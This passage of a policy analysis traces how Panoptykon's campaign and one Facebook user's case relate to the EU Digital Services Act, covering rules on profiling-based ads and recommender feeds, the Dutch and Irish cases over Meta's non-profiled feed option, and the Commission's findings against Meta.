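Panoptykon (2021) had already made both demands in an open letter on 22 September 2021, six days before the study came out. It sent the letter to the Parliament's internal market committee, which led work on the DSA. Another 49 organisations signed, including Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, according to Panoptykon's *Big Tech platforms are hurting us* (2021). The signatories did not mention Joanna, but they complained that "user controls are ineffective, especially when it comes to inference-driven targeting", which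 is very close to what Panoptykon later concluded from her feed.

The Panoptykon Foundation reported in August 2021 that the Parliament's civil liberties committee had already backed part of this in July, supporting default protection against profiling for both ads and recommendations.

On 18 November Panoptykon and three other groups held a webinar on alternative recommender systems. The speakers included the writer Cory Doctorow, the Green member of the Parliament Kim van Sparrentak and a developer of one such system. In its summary of the event, Panoptykon (2021) relied on the Facebook Files, a set of leaked internal company documents, and did not mention Joanna's case.

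Van Sparrentak's participation shows that the campaign had reached at least one lawmaker, but there is no evidence that the study changed anyone's vote or that an official document relied on it. Panoptykon's president, Szymielewicz (2026), looked back on the campaign in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, an essay for the DSA Observatory, a research project on the law. She recalls fighting for the amendment on third-party recommender systems but does not claim that the study had any influence.

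### Objections to the proposals

The advertising industry opposed new limits on profiling. IAB Europe, a trade body for digital advertising, argued that the GDPR already regulated the use of personal data and that further restrictions would hurt small businesses and publishers that rely on ads. Joanna's experience weakens the first argument, since her GDPR request had brought no meaningful answer. The second argument is stronger, because a small shop can't afford to show its ads to people who will never buy. But restricting only the use of sensitive data would cost such a shop much less than banning all profiling.

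Third-party recommender systems raise their own privacy problem. To rank Joanna's feed, an outside provider would need to see posts by her friends, who may never have agreed to that. Cambridge Analytica had obtained its data through an outside app that collected information about users' friends. The signatories answered in a footnote that providers would have to comply with the GDPR and other safeguards. This answer is rather weak, because Cambridge Analytica's conduct had shown how hard it is to police data once they leave the platform.

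### What the adopted law contains

The table compares the requests in the open letter with the final text.

| Request in 2021 | Adopted DSA |
|---|---|
| Tell users all key information about the algorithms, including their goals | Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems and the main reasons a user sees an ad |
| Give civil society groups and journalists access to data | Vetted researchers get access, including some at non-profit groups, but journalists as such do not |
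| Have independent auditors check platforms' risk assessments | Included for the largest platforms |
| Turn profiling off by default and ban deceptive interfaces | Profiling can stay on by default, but Article 25 bans deceptive and manipulative interfaces |
| Let users change the goals and parameters of recommender systems | Users can switch between the options a platform offers, and the largest platforms must offer one without profiling |
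| Let users choose third-party recommender systems | Not included |

The Commission's draft already included the option without profiling, so neither the letter nor the study was the source of it. The signatories had wanted that option to be the default. The restriction on ads that use special category data was not in the draft and was added during the negotiations.

The new duties applied to Facebook from late August 2023, four months after the Commission designated it a very large online platform. Panoptykon counted Joanna's suggested posts in June and July, so its second study cannot show that Facebook broke the DSA. Panoptykon promised to repeat the study, which would have shown whether her feed changed once the law applied. The repeat is missing from its list of publications, which runs into 2024, and Szymielewicz does not mention it in her 2026 essay.

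### Joanna's ads under the DSA

Article 26(3) bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special category data, such as health data. The ban applies even if the user gives explicit consent, which can make the use of health data lawful under the GDPR. How much the ban would help Joanna depends on whether a label such as "oncology" counts as health data.

The argument against treating an interest in oncology as health data starts from the GDPR's definition, which covers data that reveal something about a person's health status. A nurse, a student or a grieving daughter could be interested in oncology without having cancer.

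However, the EU's Court of Justice has read the category broadly. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, it held that data can receive special protection if they can reveal sensitive information, even if that information is wrong and the company was not looking for it. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though the customers might have been buying for someone else.

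On this reading, "oncology" probably counts, at least when an advertiser uses it to find patients, as some drug companies did with similar labels. But neither ruling was about an inferred interest, and a court might treat "spinal muscular atrophy" differently from a broad label like "Preventative Healthcare". "Parenting" almost certainly does not count, so companies could still use it to target ads about infant health, the kind Joanna could not get rid of.

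Ad delivery is harder to judge. Article 26(3) covers ads a platform shows on the basis of profiling, and its wording doesn't limit it to the advertiser's choices. The hypothetical charity's appeal reached an anxious user because of her past clicks. Facebook may not use those clicks to choose the ad if they reveal something about her health, but it may if they show only that she responds to charity appeals.

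A strict answer would make the legality of much ordinary ad delivery doubtful, because almost anyone's clicks eventually reveal something sensitive. But Joanna would gain little from a lenient one, since Meta had already stopped letting advertisers target many health-related interests in January 2022.

Panoptykon has tried to enforce this ban against X (formerly Twitter) rather than Facebook. It was one of nine groups behind AI Forensics' complaint, *Suspected Violations by 𝕏 of Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act* (2025). According to Agence Europe's *Nine civil society organisations urge European Commission to open a new investigation*, the evidence concerned ads that brands and public institutions had apparently targeted by traits such as political opinion and sexual orientation. A decision on the complaint could help settle how the ban applies to inferred traits.

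### Joanna's suggested posts under the DSA

Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Facebook's version is a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user follows. Joanna should therefore see no suggested posts there, which would probably help her far more than a week of clicking the hide-post button did.

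But she would also lose every suggestion she might have enjoyed, and she would still see ads, which the DSA regulates separately. Szymielewicz writes that few people choose these alternative feeds and that many who try them switch back because the experience is poor. Article 38 does not require Facebook to let a user keep her recommendations and exclude one subject, which is what Joanna wanted.

Article 25 could apply to Facebook's hide-post button. The article forbids platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that seriously impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The button might well be deceptive if Facebook promises fewer similar posts and hiding a post has no lasting effect, but a regulator would need evidence from more than one feed. Article 25 also doesn't apply to practices already covered by EU rules on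 unfair commercial practices, and a false promise to a consumer may fall under those rules instead.

Szymielewicz goes further, suggesting that ranking by engagement may itself amount to manipulation if a platform systematically exploits impulsive behaviour and gives users no meaningful way to express a considered preference. She borrows an analogy from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, in which a party guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps and the host refills it, taking this as a sign of what the guest wants. The analogy fits Joanna's case if she clicked out of fear. Applying Article 25 this way is a stretch, because the article is about interfaces and it's far from clear that a court would treat the ranking of posts as part of the interface.

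Articles 34 and 35 fit Joanna's problem better, because they concern Facebook's own design. The largest platforms must assess systemic risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them, which can include changing the recommender system. These duties concern the service as a whole and do not entitle Joanna to a different feed. Her case can illustrate a risk, but the Commission would also want to know how many people that risk affects.

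### How Panoptykon used the studies later

In their 2023 briefing on recommender systems, the Panoptykon Foundation and People vs Big Tech listed six ways these systems might create systemic risks. One was that posts acceptable in isolation can harm a vulnerable person who sees them constantly. This is almost exactly Joanna's complaint, but the evidence they gave was mostly about young people. It included the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who had seen a lot of self-harm content, and a survey of 78 young Italian patients with eating disorders. The briefing cited two of Sapieżyński's papers on Facebook ads but not the 2021 case study.

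The two groups followed this in March 2024 with People vs Big Tech's *Safe by Default*, which Szymielewicz drafted. She proposed that the default feed should use only information users had deliberately provided for that purpose and their explicit requests to see more or less of something. She also proposed a "hard stop" button that would remove an unwanted category of content altogether. The briefing also criticized buttons labelled "do not show content like this" that fail to keep similar posts away. This criticism matches Panoptykon's conclusion from Joanna's week of hiding posts, although the briefing's summary does not name the study.

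In the second part of her 2026 essay, Szymielewicz still calls for Panoptykon's more ambitious demand, competing algorithms on the big platforms, to be met. She now looks beyond the DSA to the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition rules for the largest technology companies) and the planned Digital Fairness Act.

Two texts refer to the case studies directly. Liberties, a European civil liberties network that signed the 2021 letter, links to the second study in a footnote to a text on the harms of personalised feeds. The subtitle of Panoptykon's paper *Researchers' access to platforms' data* (June 2023) presents it as lessons learned from "Algorithms of trauma".

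The DSA could do most to answer the questions the studies left open by giving researchers access to data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that Article 40 lets vetted researchers request both public and non-public data from the largest platforms. The detailed procedure has been in force since 29 October 2025. It covers research on mental health, according to *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026), an article by the British law firm RPC. A team could ask Facebook for data on thousands of users who had read a lot about illness and then begun hiding such posts. This would show whether the button for hiding posts usually helps and for how long. Szymielewicz wrote in February 2026 that the mechanism was still at an early stage.

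### The dispute over Meta's feed option

In April 2025 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, EDRi and two other organisations complained about Meta's feed option to the Irish media regulator, which supervises Meta under the DSA because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. Panoptykon was not a complainant, and the complaint does not cite Joanna's case.

Bits of Freedom's *Complaint against Meta Platforms* describes how a Facebook user on a phone needed four steps to switch from the profiled feed to the chronological one, which was under a menu item called "Feeds". When she reopened the app, Facebook put her back in the profiled feed. The complainants relied on Article 27(3), which gives users the right to "select and to modify at any time" their preferred option and requires the control to be directly and easily accessible. They argued that a right to modify a choice makes sense only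 if the choice lasts until the user changes it.

Bits of Freedom also sued Meta in Amsterdam, where a court accepted this argument on 2 October 2025. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the ruling as the first of its kind. The judges found that making people choose again at every visit led to "choice fatigue". They ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of feed and make the option easier to find on Facebook and Instagram.

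Meta argued that any order should lapse after the Dutch election that month, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri considers these arguments inconsistent, though defendants often make alternative arguments like these. The time estimate was clearly too high, since Meta reported making the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, for all but about 4% of users. Meta also argued that the matter belonged to the Commission and other regulators, not national courts. Fabbri rejects this because the DSA can also be enforced through private lawsuits, but he notes that the Commission has issued no guidance on how such a control should work.

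The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026) upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. The judges did not decide whether Meta had broken the DSA, because Meta had withdrawn that part of its appeal and planned to contest the point in full proceedings. They wrote of "(alleged) ongoing unlawful conduct", so the complainants overstated the judgment when they wrote in EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026) that the court had confirmed Meta's unlawful conduct. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the company was "confident in our compliance with the DSA". According to Fabbri, Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine how the lower courts applied the law.

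Meta changed its apps only in the Netherlands, so the Dutch ruling does not help users in Poland, but a decision by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, could lead to changes across the EU. On 5 May 2026 the regulator opened separate formal investigations into Facebook and Instagram (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). The regulator is examining whether users can easily choose a feed without profiling and whether Meta uses manipulation to steer them away from it. Neither its announcement nor the Dutch appeal judgment mentions Panoptykon's studies.

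### The Commission's cases against Meta

The Commission's two most recent steps against Meta have little to do with Joanna's complaint. On 30 November 2026, it made binding Meta's commitments on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Three days later, it preliminarily found that the company had failed to protect users from scam ads (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). That case concerns fraud, but the appeals that upset Joanna could be honest.

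An earlier case comes much closer. On 10 July 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had not adequately assessed how features such as highly personalised recommendations and endless scrolling affect users' physical and mental well-being, including that of "vulnerable adults". The Commission wants Meta to make its recommender system less dependent on engagement. This resembles what Panoptykon had asked for, but the announcement doesn't mention the case studies. The finding is also about compulsive use, while Joanna's main objection was to what Facebook showed her, however long she spent there.

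Meta can still contest the July findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A separate investigation concerns "rabbit hole" effects, in which a recommender system draws people deeper into one kind of content. These effects are closer to Joanna's experience, but the Commission describes the investigation as an inquiry into the exploitation of minors, and Joanna is an adult.
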